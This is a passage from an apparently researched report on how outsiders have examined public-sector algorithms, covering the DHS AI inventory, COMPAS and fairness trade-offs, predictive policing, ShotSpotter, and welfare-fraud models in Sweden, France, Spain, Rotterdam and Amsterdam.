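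FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that when DHS revised its entries in July 2026, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) took a tool called Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity out of the high-impact class. CBP gave no reason and deleted the answers about risk that it had already published. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, said that CBP "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it."

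A system's stage of development, like its class, can affect what its entry discloses about safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relabelled its licence-plate tool as a pilot, although DHS had previously said the tool became operational in September 2025. Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards. ICE also deleted all the entry's answers about safeguards, where it had reported only that the work was in progress. By contrast, the airport security agency moved a screening tool called Answer Engine into the high-impact class and published information about how it manages the risks.

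### A veterans' health score

An agency can replace a detailed answer with a blank even when the question stays the same. The Department of Veterans Affairs did this for its Care Assessment Needs score, which estimates how likely a patient is to need hospital care or die.

| Question | Answer in 2024 | Answer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What data does it use? | Demographics, medical conditions, laboratory results, medications, use of health care, social circumstances and history, vital signs | Blank |
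| Which demographic variables does the model use? | Race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age, socioeconomic status | Blank |
| Does it involve personally identifiable information? | No | Blank |

The 2024 answers could not prove discrimination, because a model can use race without treating anyone unfairly and the entry had no results for each group. But a researcher who read the 2024 entry would have known to ask whether two veterans with the same illnesses could receive different scores because of their race, and might also have asked how a system that uses patients' laboratory results could involve no personally identifiable information. Someone who read only the 2025 entry would have had no reason to ask either question. As Das and colleagues point out, nothing indicates that the system itself had changed.

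This loss was atypical of the inventory. Das and colleagues looked at 548 matched systems for which agencies had to describe the data in both years. Agencies added a description to 140 and removed one from 46. How much a reader could learn about a system's data depended more on the agency running it than on the system. The Justice Department accounted for 105 of the additions, and Veterans Affairs for 34 of the removals. Gains and losses were closer for answers about personal information, with 102 gained and 90 lost.

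Agencies also rewrote their answers from one year to the next. ICE used a tool called Hurricane Score to rate people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. In 2024 ICE named both false positives and bias as possible sources of error, listed country of origin among the demographic features, and reported an established process for contesting the result. In 2025 it mentioned only false positives, left out country of origin, and said the law ruled out an appeal. ICE did not explain whether it had changed the model or only its description.

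Das and colleagues recommend permanent identification numbers, a visible history of old answers, and a stated reason whenever a system enters or leaves the high-impact class. They also want agencies to distinguish answers they have not yet supplied from those the law lets them withhold. These changes would have preserved the 2024 description of the veterans' score and made the revisions to Hurricane Score obvious. Agencies would still have no duty to publish error rates.

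### What outsiders learned from the entries

Despite these faults, reporters have found useful evidence in the inventory. DHS listed 238 uses of AI in January 2026, including 86 in law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The new entries that FedScoop noticed included Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration agents use to identify people. An agent photographs someone's face, and software compares the photo with government records and returns possible matches with names and dates of birth.

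According to Wikipedia's *Mobile Fortify*, the technology news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025, using leaked emails and the user manual. The inventory entries came seven months later, but they added several facts that the leak had left open.

DHS named the Japanese company NEC as the app's supplier in its inventory, which settled a lingering question, according to the trade news site Biometric Update. Outsiders who know the supplier can look for its contracts and for independent tests of its products. In ICE's entry, DHS also disclosed that the app had been operational since 20 May 2025, and that CBP owned and ran the matching models while ICE only saw the results. A lawyer seeking test results would therefore know to ask CBP as well as ICE.

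WIRED's *Here's the Company That Sold DHS ICE's Notorious Face Recognition App* also points out that both agencies' entries described the app as high-impact and already deployed, while ICE reported that it was still developing an appeals process. By its own account, ICE had been using the app for eight months without a finished way for people to challenge a match. This is good evidence of a procedural failure, and it is hard for ICE to dispute because ICE supplied it.

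Evidence that the app harmed people came from news reports rather than the inventory. 404 Media reported that agents detained a woman after the app misidentified her twice. WIRED later reviewed government records and concluded that the app was not designed to reliably identify people in the street and that DHS had deployed it without its usual privacy scrutiny, according to an extract in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are*. The same extract includes an estimate that the app had been used more than 100,000 times. The inventory template included no question about the number of uses or mistakes.

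An annual inventory can also miss a change in who uses a system. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces to Verify* (Cox, June 2026) reported that ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand agencies access to a face-recognition app for checking immigration status. If ICE did so, the harm from wrong matches could grow greatly between inventories, even if the software stayed the same.

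In another case, the discovery came from the inventory itself. In January 2026 DHS listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed. In July it listed the tool as deployed, with a start date of June 2025. By comparing the two versions, FedScoop could show that the January entry was false and that ICE had used a high-impact tool for about a year before saying so publicly. Bowman still called the July entry an example of good disclosure, because ICE named the supplier, the risks and what it was doing about them.

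Watchdogs have also used the inventory to survey DHS's technology as a whole. Shah (2025), a co-founder of the campaign group Just Futures Law, published findings from an analysis of it, and Tech Policy Press (2026) used the January release in an article about surveillance tools in American cities. But they could not assume it was complete. The legal site Lawfare reports that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed only 23, according to records that Just Futures Law and two other groups obtained through freedom-of-information litigation.

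DHS's coverage then improved. Its next inventory listed 158 active uses, up from 67 in the 2023 version, according to the law and policy site Just Security. DHS said the inventory now included every use the government's rules covered, even where it had to keep some details secret. An outsider cannot confirm that claim from the inventory alone, so internal records like those the campaigners obtained remain the better check.

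Cases where an entry got a system stopped are harder to find. ICE retired Hurricane Score in July 2026, more than seven years after first using it. The tool's entries had given critics grounds for complaint, including possible bias and the lack of an appeal. But FedScoop reported no official reason for the decision, and DHS did not answer its request for comment before publication. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, guessed that the tool had not helped ICE as intended.

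## Can harm be shown from what a system did, without seeing inside it?

Agencies rarely publish error rates in their registers, so outsiders who suspect that a system does harm often have to calculate the rates themselves. For this they need records of what the system did to many people and what happened to those people afterwards, but not the code or the weights. Journalists and auditors have tried this with court risk scores, crime forecasts, gunshot alerts and fraud checks. In two of the four cases, the operator later switched the system off.

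### Unequal errors in a Florida county

The best-known attempt is ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the newsroom chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. Through a public records request to the sheriff's office, the newsroom obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, when a judge decides whether to release or detain them. It then matched these people by name and date of birth to criminal records from the county clerk's website. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

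COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated a score above 4 as a prediction that the person would be arrested again within two years. ProPublica had two years of follow-up data for 7,214 people, most of them Black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Not arrested again, but scored above 4 | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
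| Arrested again, but scored 4 or below | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Scores above 4 that proved right | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have scored above 4. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied with a measure like the one in the last row. It argued that a fair score should be right equally often for each group, which statisticians call predictive parity. It showed that COMPAS came close to this, and the figures on both sides were correct.

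*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many people with new arrests in its dataset, which inflated the overall rate of new arrests by about 24%. The mistake did not affect the 45% and 23% figures, because ProPublica calculated those only among people with no new arrest.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a tool like COMPAS generally cannot pass both tests when one group has a higher rate of new arrests than the other. Let *p* be the share of a group arrested again, known as its base rate. Let PPV be the share of high scores that prove right, FNR the share of people arrested again who had low scores, and FPR the share of people not arrested again who had high scores. These are always related as follows:

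FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV but a different *p*, they cannot have both the same FNR and the same FPR.

Suppose there are 1,000 people in each of two groups, and police will arrest 500 of the first group again and 400 of the second. In each group, a tool gives high scores to 60% of the people who will be arrested again, and 60% of its high scores are correct. In the first group, it gives 500 high scores, of which 300 are right and 200 are wrong. Those 200 people are 40% of the 500 who are not arrested again. In the second group, it gives 400 high scores, of which 240 are right and 160 are wrong. Those 160 people are 27% of the 600 who are not arrested again. So although both 60% rates are the same across the groups, people who are not arrested again are more likely to get a high score if they are in the first group.

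Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a more general version in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). The only exceptions are when the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. The result applies to any way of assigning risk scores, including a judge's own estimates.

An outsider therefore cannot prove that a tool is badly built by showing only that its errors fall unequally, since some measure of fairness will nearly always fail. Unequal errors can still do harm. Chouldechova shows that if a high score brings a harsher penalty, people who do not reoffend will on average receive harsher penalties in the group with the higher false positive rate. An operator could make the error rates more equal by using a different cut-off for each group, but high scores would then be right more often in one group than in the other. A legislature or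 court has to decide which inequality matters more, but outsiders can use output data to measure both.

### A gap without a cause

The Broward records did not show why the errors were unequal. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* notes that COMPAS uses 137 questions, none about race. Northpointe told ProPublica that the formula included education and employment, but kept the specific calculations secret. In the statistical model that Cynthia Rudin criticised, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal records to get a higher score.

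Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to work out part of the formula from the same data. Northpointe's documentation described a weighted sum in which each extra year of age lowers the score by a fixed amount. If so, the lowest scores at each age should form a straight line. They formed a curve instead, falling by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33 but by only 0.021 points a year after 50. When the researchers subtracted this estimated effect of age, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race.

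Rudin and her colleagues blame ProPublica for assuming that age had a linear effect. This is not quite fair, because ProPublica's published model sorted people into three age bands, though these were crude enough to put a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old in the same band. The reconstruction by Rudin and her colleagues was also incomplete. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items on education, work and substance abuse, and they accept that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm their result. Two careful analyses of the same outputs therefore reached different conclusions about the cause, and access to the formula could have settled much of the dispute.

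ProPublica's work led to years of research on what fairness means, but courts kept using COMPAS. In July 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed its use, with warnings, in *State v. Loomis*.

### Forecasts that police ignored

ProPublica could check COMPAS because the courts recorded new arrests anyway. Reporters had more trouble checking Geolitica (called PredPol until 2021), which sold American police departments daily forecasts of where crimes would happen. According to *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases*, by Sankin, Mehrotra and colleagues, the company had sent out more than 5.9 million forecasts, and reporters found millions of them on an unsecured server. The forecasts disproportionately sent police to low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

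To test whether the forecasts were right, the reporters also needed to know which places police had visited. If officers went to a location and no crime occurred, either the forecast was wrong or the patrol had deterred the crime. The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology, asked 38 departments for their patrol records. Only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied enough to use.

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) describes the calculation. Geolitica made 23,760 forecasts for Plainfield between 25 February and 18 December 2018. The Markup removed 129 forecasts for locations that officers had visited and compared the remaining 23,631 with crime reports obtained through a public records request. A forecast counted as correct if someone reported the right type of crime in that place during that police shift. Geolitica said its forecasts covered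 squares 500 feet across, but The Markup used 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses.

Fewer than 100 forecasts were correct, or under 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault, and 0.1% for burglary.

These percentages exaggerate the software's failure. Geolitica made about 80 forecasts a day, while Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant types in the whole period. Even if each crime had matched a forecast, only 1.4% of the forecasts would have been correct. A fairer measure is the share of crimes the software predicted, which was 34 of 336, or 10%. To judge whether 10% is good, an analyst would need to know how many crimes police could predict with a simple rule, such as returning to the blocks that had the most crime the year before. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which had also used the software, wrote that many officers believed they could make similar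 predictions from experience.

Geolitica did not reply to The Markup, but Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police did. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (The Markup, 2023) quotes him as saying, "I don’t believe we really used it that often, if at all." The department had paid $20,500 for the first year and had since dropped the software. WIRED had already reported that Geolitica would close at the end of 2023, so the analysis came too late to change much.

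It also gave no evidence of harm to anyone in Plainfield. Police made five arrests in forecast locations during the period, and none could have resulted from a forecast. The other 37 departments could not identify any arrest that resulted from one. The forecasts may have had little effect, or the departments may not have recorded when officers acted on them. Without such records, an outsider can show that a system is inaccurate but not that its mistakes hurt anyone.

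### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

Chicago's inspector general, a city watchdog, used its official access to police and emergency records to examine ShotSpotter, a network of microphones used to detect gunfire. An algorithm flags sounds that resemble gunshots and estimates where they came from. A company employee then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. Chicago was paying $33 million for three years of the service.

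The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers all 50,176 alerts that led to a police response between January 2020 and May 2021. The city recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them. Police found evidence of a gun-related crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. Even if all 8,346 alerts without a recorded outcome had involved a gun crime, the share of all alerts would have been about 26%.

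The inspector general also matched alerts with reports of street stops. Only 1,056 alerts, or 2.1%, could be connected with at least one stop, and police recovered a gun in 152 of these cases. Another 1,366 reports mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match any alert, so the inspector general's staff read a sample of 72. In ten of these, officers said that frequent alerts in the neighbourhood had influenced their decision to stop someone or what they did during the stop. One officer searched a man partly for this reason and found no weapon. Inspecting ShotSpotter's algorithm would not have revealed this use of past alerts.

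The company, since renamed SoundThinking, rejects the idea that an alert is false whenever police find nothing. Its *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that the recording is itself evidence of gunfire, and that a gunman may collect the shell casings or witnesses may leave before officers arrive. Citing an analytics firm, the company puts its false positive rate at 0.5% across all customers. It also says Chicago police learned from its alerts of more than 800 gunshot victims whom no one had reported to 911.

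SoundThinking is right that finding no evidence of a shot does not prove there wasn't one. But this also makes its own figure hard to accept, because showing a rate as low as 0.5% would require independent confirmation of gunfire in most of the cases where police found no evidence of it. A controlled test would be more informative. Testers could fire guns and set off fireworks near the microphones at known times, then count the alerts. The inspector general made no recommendations and said that better records might be needed to judge whether the service was worth its cost.

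A log of alerts also omits shootings the microphones missed, so finding those requires a separate list of shootings. Type Investigations (2024), with the newspaper South Side Weekly, reported an analysis that found ShotSpotter had routinely failed to detect shootings in the areas it covered.

The City of Chicago (2024) announced in February 2024 that it would not renew the contract and shut the system down that September. This came three years after the inspector general's report and followed a long political fight, so the report was at most one of the causes. The city may reverse the decision. In November 2026, voters overwhelmingly supported bringing back gunshot detection, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. Lum's (2026) *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* reports that two weeks later the city council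 gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay.

### A Swedish fraud score

The clearest success for this method came in Sweden, where the Social Insurance Agency pays a benefit to parents who stay at home with a sick child. The agency used a machine-learning model to decide which claims to investigate for fraud. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports had earlier obtained Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model itself. In Sweden, it worked with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet and relied instead on records of the people the system had selected. They obtained an unpublished dataset covering thousands of applicants, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *Here we go, with another predictive algorithm-driven bias machine* (2024).

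With help from eight academic experts, the reporters ran several statistical tests of fairness. The model selected women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a university education too often. It was also more likely to flag people from these groups when they had done nothing wrong, the same kind of error ProPublica found in COMPAS. The reporters published their code and data so others could check the work.

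The fairness theorem applies here too, so a higher rate of wrongful flags does not by itself show that the model was badly designed. But the agency was investigating people for fraud, and Lighthouse Reports described parents left without money for basic needs. So the reporters could connect the disparity with harm to particular families, which The Markup could not do in Plainfield.

The human rights group Amnesty International (2024), which had reviewed the methods, called on the agency to stop using the system immediately. The reporters had supplied the evidence, but the agency discontinued the model only after Sweden's data protection authority, a regulator with legal powers, became involved in June 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

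### The people nobody checked

An agency looking for fraud learns the truth only about the people it investigates, so an outsider cannot tell whether a group is flagged more often because it makes more errors. The remedy is to also check a random sample of the people the agency would not otherwise investigate.

The city that scores benefit claims flagged 700 people in group A and 300 in group B. Suppose it now checks 500 randomly chosen unflagged claims from each group.

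| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims without a flag | 4,300 | 4,700 |
| Errors in a random 500 of them | 5 (1%) | 20 (4%) |
| Estimated errors in all unflagged claims | 43 | 188 |
| Errors found in flagged claims | 70 | 60 |
| Estimated errors in total | 113 | 248 |

Group B makes more than twice as many errors as group A but receives fewer than half as many flags. This is much stronger evidence of a misaligned deployment than the flags alone. If 8% of the sampled unflagged claims from group A and 1% of those from group B had contained errors, the estimated totals would have been 414 and 107. Group A's extra flags would then have reflected a real difference in errors, which would have cleared the system of this suspicion.

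The estimates are rough because they are based on 25 errors. The city would also have to check 1,000 people it has no reason to suspect, so it should keep paying them during the checks.

A random sample cannot correct an outcome that officials measure badly. ProPublica wanted to know who committed another crime but could only see whom the police arrested. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, arrest data will exaggerate how often its members reoffend relative to other groups, and COMPAS will look more accurate for that group than it is. A score can also change the outcome it predicts. If a judge detains someone because of a high score, that person has little chance to be arrested again, so nobody learns whether the prediction was right.

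### Who may see the logs

These analyses depended on a strong open-records law, an unsecured server, an official auditor and an unpublished dataset. Records will become more common once the EU AI Act's logging requirement applies. Article 12 requires the logs to help people identify risks and monitor how a system operates, but mostly lets developers decide what to record.

The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. Their logs must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. An auditor could use such a log to review the matches. But the log need not include inputs that produced no match, so the auditor could not use it to find people on a watchlist whom the system missed.

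The Act's minimum retention period of six months may also be too short. ProPublica needed two years of follow-up to judge a COMPAS score. An operator that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them long before anyone could do a similar analysis.

The EU AI Act gives access mainly to officials. Under Article 21, a national authority can obtain a supplier's logs with a reasoned request. Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, demand documentation kept under the Act. If the documentation doesn't show whether someone has broken the law, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, to arrange technical tests. Journalists and researchers have no such right, so they would still have to rely on freedom-of-information law, a leak or a cooperative official.

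### Hundreds of millions of public records

The EU has published logs on a huge scale in another field, content moderation. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send the European Commission a record of each decision to remove or restrict a user's content, and the Commission has published these records in a database since September 2023. Each record is legally called a statement of reasons, but the database works more like a deployment log.

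In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023) analysed 156 million records of moderation decisions covering two months. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X, and X reported using no automation. These differences may reflect how the companies moderate content or only how they report it.

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) examined all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, they compared these records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, especially in X's data. Kaushal and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, partly blame the database's design, which gives platforms much discretion over what they report.

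Even accurate records would omit what an overseer most needs. The database does not include the posts themselves, so a reader cannot judge whether a platform was right to remove them. It also leaves out posts that the platform allowed, so a researcher cannot calculate whether one group's posts are more likely to be removed, and it does not show which decisions the platform reversed on appeal. The inspector general could calculate how often police found evidence of a gun crime after about 50,000 Chicago alerts because most of the alerts had a recorded outcome. Someone with all 353 million moderation records can count the removed posts but cannot tell how many were removed by mistake. Approved researchers can ask the largest platforms for more data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which could let them check a random sample of removed posts against the platforms' stated reasons.

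## Can outsiders obtain the code, and what has it shown?

Outsiders with good records of a system's outputs can show that it treats groups unequally, but they often cannot tell why. Some have therefore asked governments for the code, usually under freedom-of-information law. In five European cases, all about welfare payments, outsiders sought a system's code, its model or the government's tests of it.

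### An electricity subsidy in Spain

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount of 25% or 40% on their electricity bills, according to the competition regulator (CNMC, 2018). Since late 2017, a government program called BOSCO has decided who qualifies. Spain's Supreme Court describes how it works in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025). An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO checks them against the legal conditions and shows a green or red flag, which the company must follow. A refused applicant can complain to a consumer office, but a red flag comes without reasons, so the applicant has little idea what to dispute.

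In 2018 existing recipients had to apply again under stricter rules. The procedure was so confusing that Civio, the Madrid non-profit that later sued for the code, built an online calculator with the CNMC to tell people whether they qualified. The calculator helped more than 300,000 people, according to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), and gave them an answer to compare with BOSCO's. Dozens of applicants called Civio to say the program had wrongly refused them. FSFE describes one of them, a retired widow whom BOSCO rejected even though the rules entitled her to the discount despite an income above the usual limit.

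Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, its test results, any other documents explaining how it worked, and its source code. The ministry did not reply, so in November 2018 Civio complained to the Council of Transparency and Good Governance, which rules on such disputes. In February 2019 the council, citing intellectual property, ordered the ministry to release everything except the code.

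The documents were enough for Civio to establish that BOSCO was turning down eligible people. Civio told the courts that the program rejected widows who qualified and required large families to give a form of consent that the rules did not mention. Civio says it worked with officials to reduce the problems, though it is unclear how many they corrected.

Outsiders found errors in BOSCO before any of them had seen its code. The first evidence came from people who knew their own circumstances, and the explanation came from technical documents. This supports disclosing a system's internals, but it suggests that the specification can matter more than the code. If officials misread the law in writing the specification, anyone can find the mistake by comparing the two. Finding a programmer's mistake, such as a wrong income limit, takes the code or a well-chosen test. Civio still had good reason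 to ask for the code, because it could not rule out such mistakes.

The size of the harm is uncertain. Civio reported in 2019 that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were receiving the discount, while FSFE puts the figure at almost 1.5 million of an estimated 4.5 million. Neither comparison measures BOSCO's mistakes, because the complicated procedure stopped many people from applying.

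### Why the court ordered release

Civio went to court in June 2019 and lost twice, in December 2021 and April 2024. The government had already cited security and intellectual property as objections before the transparency council, and in court it supported the security argument with two technical reports. A senior official in charge of the ministry's computer systems warned that an attacker could study the code, find an unknown flaw and reach applicants' personal data, including records of disability or gender-based violence. The official said the attacker might also use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre said that revealing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe.

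The Tribunal Supremo reversed both rulings on 11 September 2025. It agreed with the government that BOSCO was a computer program protected by copyright, and rejected Civio's argument that it was exempt, as laws and official decisions are. But under Spain's transparency law, an authority that relies on an exception must weigh the likely harm against the public interest in access. Copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment. That purpose mattered much less here, because the state had written the program itself for a public task and was not selling it.

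The court also thought the state could protect its copyright without refusing access. The state could forbid Civio to share the code or use it for any other purpose, and require a signed promise of confidentiality. The court's order imposed none of these conditions. If the government imposed them, Civio could check the program, but other experts might not be able to check Civio's conclusions, so the release would be closer to a private inspection than to publication.

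The court accepted the lower courts' finding that disclosure carried some security risk, but objected that they had not weighed this risk against anything. The Cryptologic Centre's warning applied to every program, so if it were enough to justify refusal, nobody could obtain the source code of public software. The code contained no applicants' data, and independent readers might find flaws that officials had missed and could then repair. The court pointed out that the government had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, despite the sensitive information involved.

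The public interest in disclosure was stronger because BOSCO made the decision itself, gave no reasons, and could repeat a single error across thousands of applications. No independent authority supervised such programs. The court also held that the ministry's explanation of how BOSCO worked was not enough, because nobody could use it to check exactly whether the program's instructions matched the law. Civio's experience partly supports this, since it found some errors through the documents but could not use them to rule out others.

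By then the transparency council, which had first withheld the code, had changed its mind about public algorithms and withdrawn from the case.

The ruling's scope is open to argument. Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* claims that any public algorithm affecting people's rights must now be transparent. The judgment holds only that transparency may "sometimes" require access to code. A company-owned fraud model that only ranks claims for staff to check would lack several of the features that helped Civio win.

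In *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos*, Boix Palop (2026) calls the ruling a turning point but wants to go further. He argues that an algorithm that determines official decisions serves the same function as a regulation, so the state should have to publish it as it publishes regulations, without outsiders having to ask. He acknowledges that most Spanish legal scholars have rejected this comparison, and the Tribunal Supremo did not adopt it either. He also accepts that the comparison fits learned models less well, because even their programmers may be unable to predict the outputs. For those models, he wants the training data and technical parameters disclosed too.

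### Winning without getting the code

Civio reported that it still did not have the code at the end of 2025. In August 2026, its public case file included BOSCO's functional analysis and the court's ruling but still no source code, and there was no announcement of a handover on its *News* page. The most important court victory for access to code had not yet led to any findings from the code.

Civio has begun to test whether other agencies respect the ruling. According to *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026), the group received €25,000 to prepare new requests, including for algorithms used in social security and public employment services. It plans to record the arguments agencies use to refuse and choose two or three cases for further litigation.

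Delay of this kind is common in Spain. Civio counted 324 transparency rulings that central government had not complied with between 2015 and March 2025, and another 942 at regional and local level. These rulings cover all types of records, and a failure rate can't be calculated without the total number of rulings. But the counts do show that a favourable ruling may have little effect unless somebody can enforce it.

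### The French family-benefits score

French law gives outsiders more access in principle. A 2016 law treats source code as a government document that officials must release in certain circumstances, but French courts have since blocked access in some cases, as FSFE notes.

The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net used the right of access to request the code that the national family-benefits agency, the CNAF, uses to score households. The score runs from 0 to 1 and helps the agency choose whose benefits to check. It covers about 13 million households, with more than 30 million people. The agency refused to release the version in use, arguing that people could use it to avoid detection. It did release older versions, the most recent of which had gone out of use in 2018. La Quadrature du Net published them in November 2023.

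The code revealed a great deal because the model was simple. The CNAF used logistic regression, which adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each characteristic and then converts the total into a probability. If *z* is the total, the score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose a household's total is −3, giving a score of about 0.05. If one characteristic adds 1.1, the total rises to −1.9 and the score to about 0.13. These numbers are invented, but the released files included the real amounts the model had learned, so readers had the decision rule itself and could do the same calculation for any household.

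La Quadrature du Net found that having a low income, being unemployed, receiving the minimum income benefit, living in a poor neighbourhood and spending a large share of income on rent each raised a household's score. One of the largest increases applied to people who received the disabled adults' allowance while working. The group compared the scores of invented households to show how these characteristics combined.

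Few of these facts could have come from a register entry, and an analyst with only the outputs would have struggled to separate the effect of disability from that of low income. The code was therefore strong evidence of what caused high scores, but weaker evidence of discrimination. The CNAF replied that it was looking for overpayments, which are more common when a household's income changes often or its benefits are complicated to calculate. A disabled person who works may have to report changes more often, and so make more mistakes. To judge that defence, an outsider would need the results of checks on a random sample of households, including ones with low scores.

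The code's age also limited its use, because the CNAF could say it had since changed the model, and critics could not test whether the changes mattered. But critics could still find specific criteria in it to challenge. In October 2024, 15 organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring, arguing that it discriminated and broke data protection law. The code helped them bring the case, but a court still had to decide whether the agency was entitled to use such criteria.

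### Rotterdam's model and its data

Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained much more from Rotterdam. Between 2017 and 2021 the city used a machine-learning model, first built by the consultancy Accenture, to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of breaking the rules. Lighthouse had asked many European cities for similar material, and only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. The city also supplied a list of the model's inputs, evaluations of its performance and the handbook its data scientists used. It withheld the trained model until the reporters raised the prospect of court action.

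The reporters also had the training data, which described 12,707 past investigations. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person and combined 500 decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no questions. Nobody could have worked out the behaviour of a model that large by reading it.

The reporters ran the model, changing one characteristic at a time and recording the new score. They could also compare the scores of real groups in the training data. Their analysis, published in March 2023, found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. Some inputs were caseworkers' subjective judgments, including comments on a person's appearance. For certain comments, the input recorded only whether a caseworker had written something, so praise and criticism could affect the score in the same way.

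That last finding shows why it helps to have the model and its inputs. A log of scores would have shown that some people ranked higher than others, but not that the city had converted a favourable remark into the same number as an unfavourable one. This was a specific design mistake, so the city could have used the finding to correct the system.

Changing a single characteristic is a limited test. People with children, for example, usually also differ in housing, income and relationships, so changing only whether someone has children may create a profile unlike any real recipient's. The reporters' access to real cases helped with this problem, but those cases involved people the city had already investigated. The reporters therefore could not establish how many people in the whole welfare population the model had wrongly sent for investigation.

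The analysis came too late to stop the harm. Rotterdam had suspended the model in 2021, two years before the public learned in detail how it worked, partly because the city's own audit office had criticised it for the risk of bias. The reporters mainly contributed evidence for people dealing with similar systems elsewhere. Rotterdam's release of the model also made it harder for other cities to claim that releasing one was impossible.

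### Amsterdam opens a failed experiment

In 2025 Amsterdam went further and cooperated with reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw who wanted to examine Smart Check, the city's attempt to build a fair model for deciding which welfare applications needed a closer look. The city gave them technical documents and let them analyse versions of the model and results from its trial, while protecting applicants' personal data.

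Smart Check was meant to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. It used 15 characteristics, which did not include nationality or gender. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff could see what had raised a score. Officials tested it for bias and consulted experts and the Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients.

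The tests found that the first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. Developers responded by reweighting the training data, which makes some past cases influence the model more than others. For example, if past investigators had concentrated on one group, so that it supplied far more of the confirmed errors than it should, giving those cases less weight would reduce their influence. The change made Smart Check look fairer on the data the city already had.

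In 2023 Amsterdam tried Smart Check on new applications. The bias reappeared in another form, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city abandoned the project that November.

This is the clearest case of a model's internals and its usage records providing different information. Smart Check was easy to interpret, and its developers had tested it before use, but neither fact predicted how it would behave with new applicants. The city learned that from a log of the model's choices and what investigators then found. An outsider who had received the model and its test results before the trial might reasonably have approved it.

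The Participation Council, which represented welfare recipients, had objected on other grounds. It questioned whether the city should use such a system on applicants at all, given the harm that suspicion had already done to Dutch families. Examining the model could not settle that question, because the objection would have applied even if the model were accurate and unbiased.

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check because of its own evaluation, about a year and a half before the reporters published theirs. Outsiders could still check the city's account of the failure and explain it to other governments. The timing also made openness easier, because a city risks less by opening a system it has abandoned than one it uses to decide thousands of applications every month.

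### A British fairness analysis

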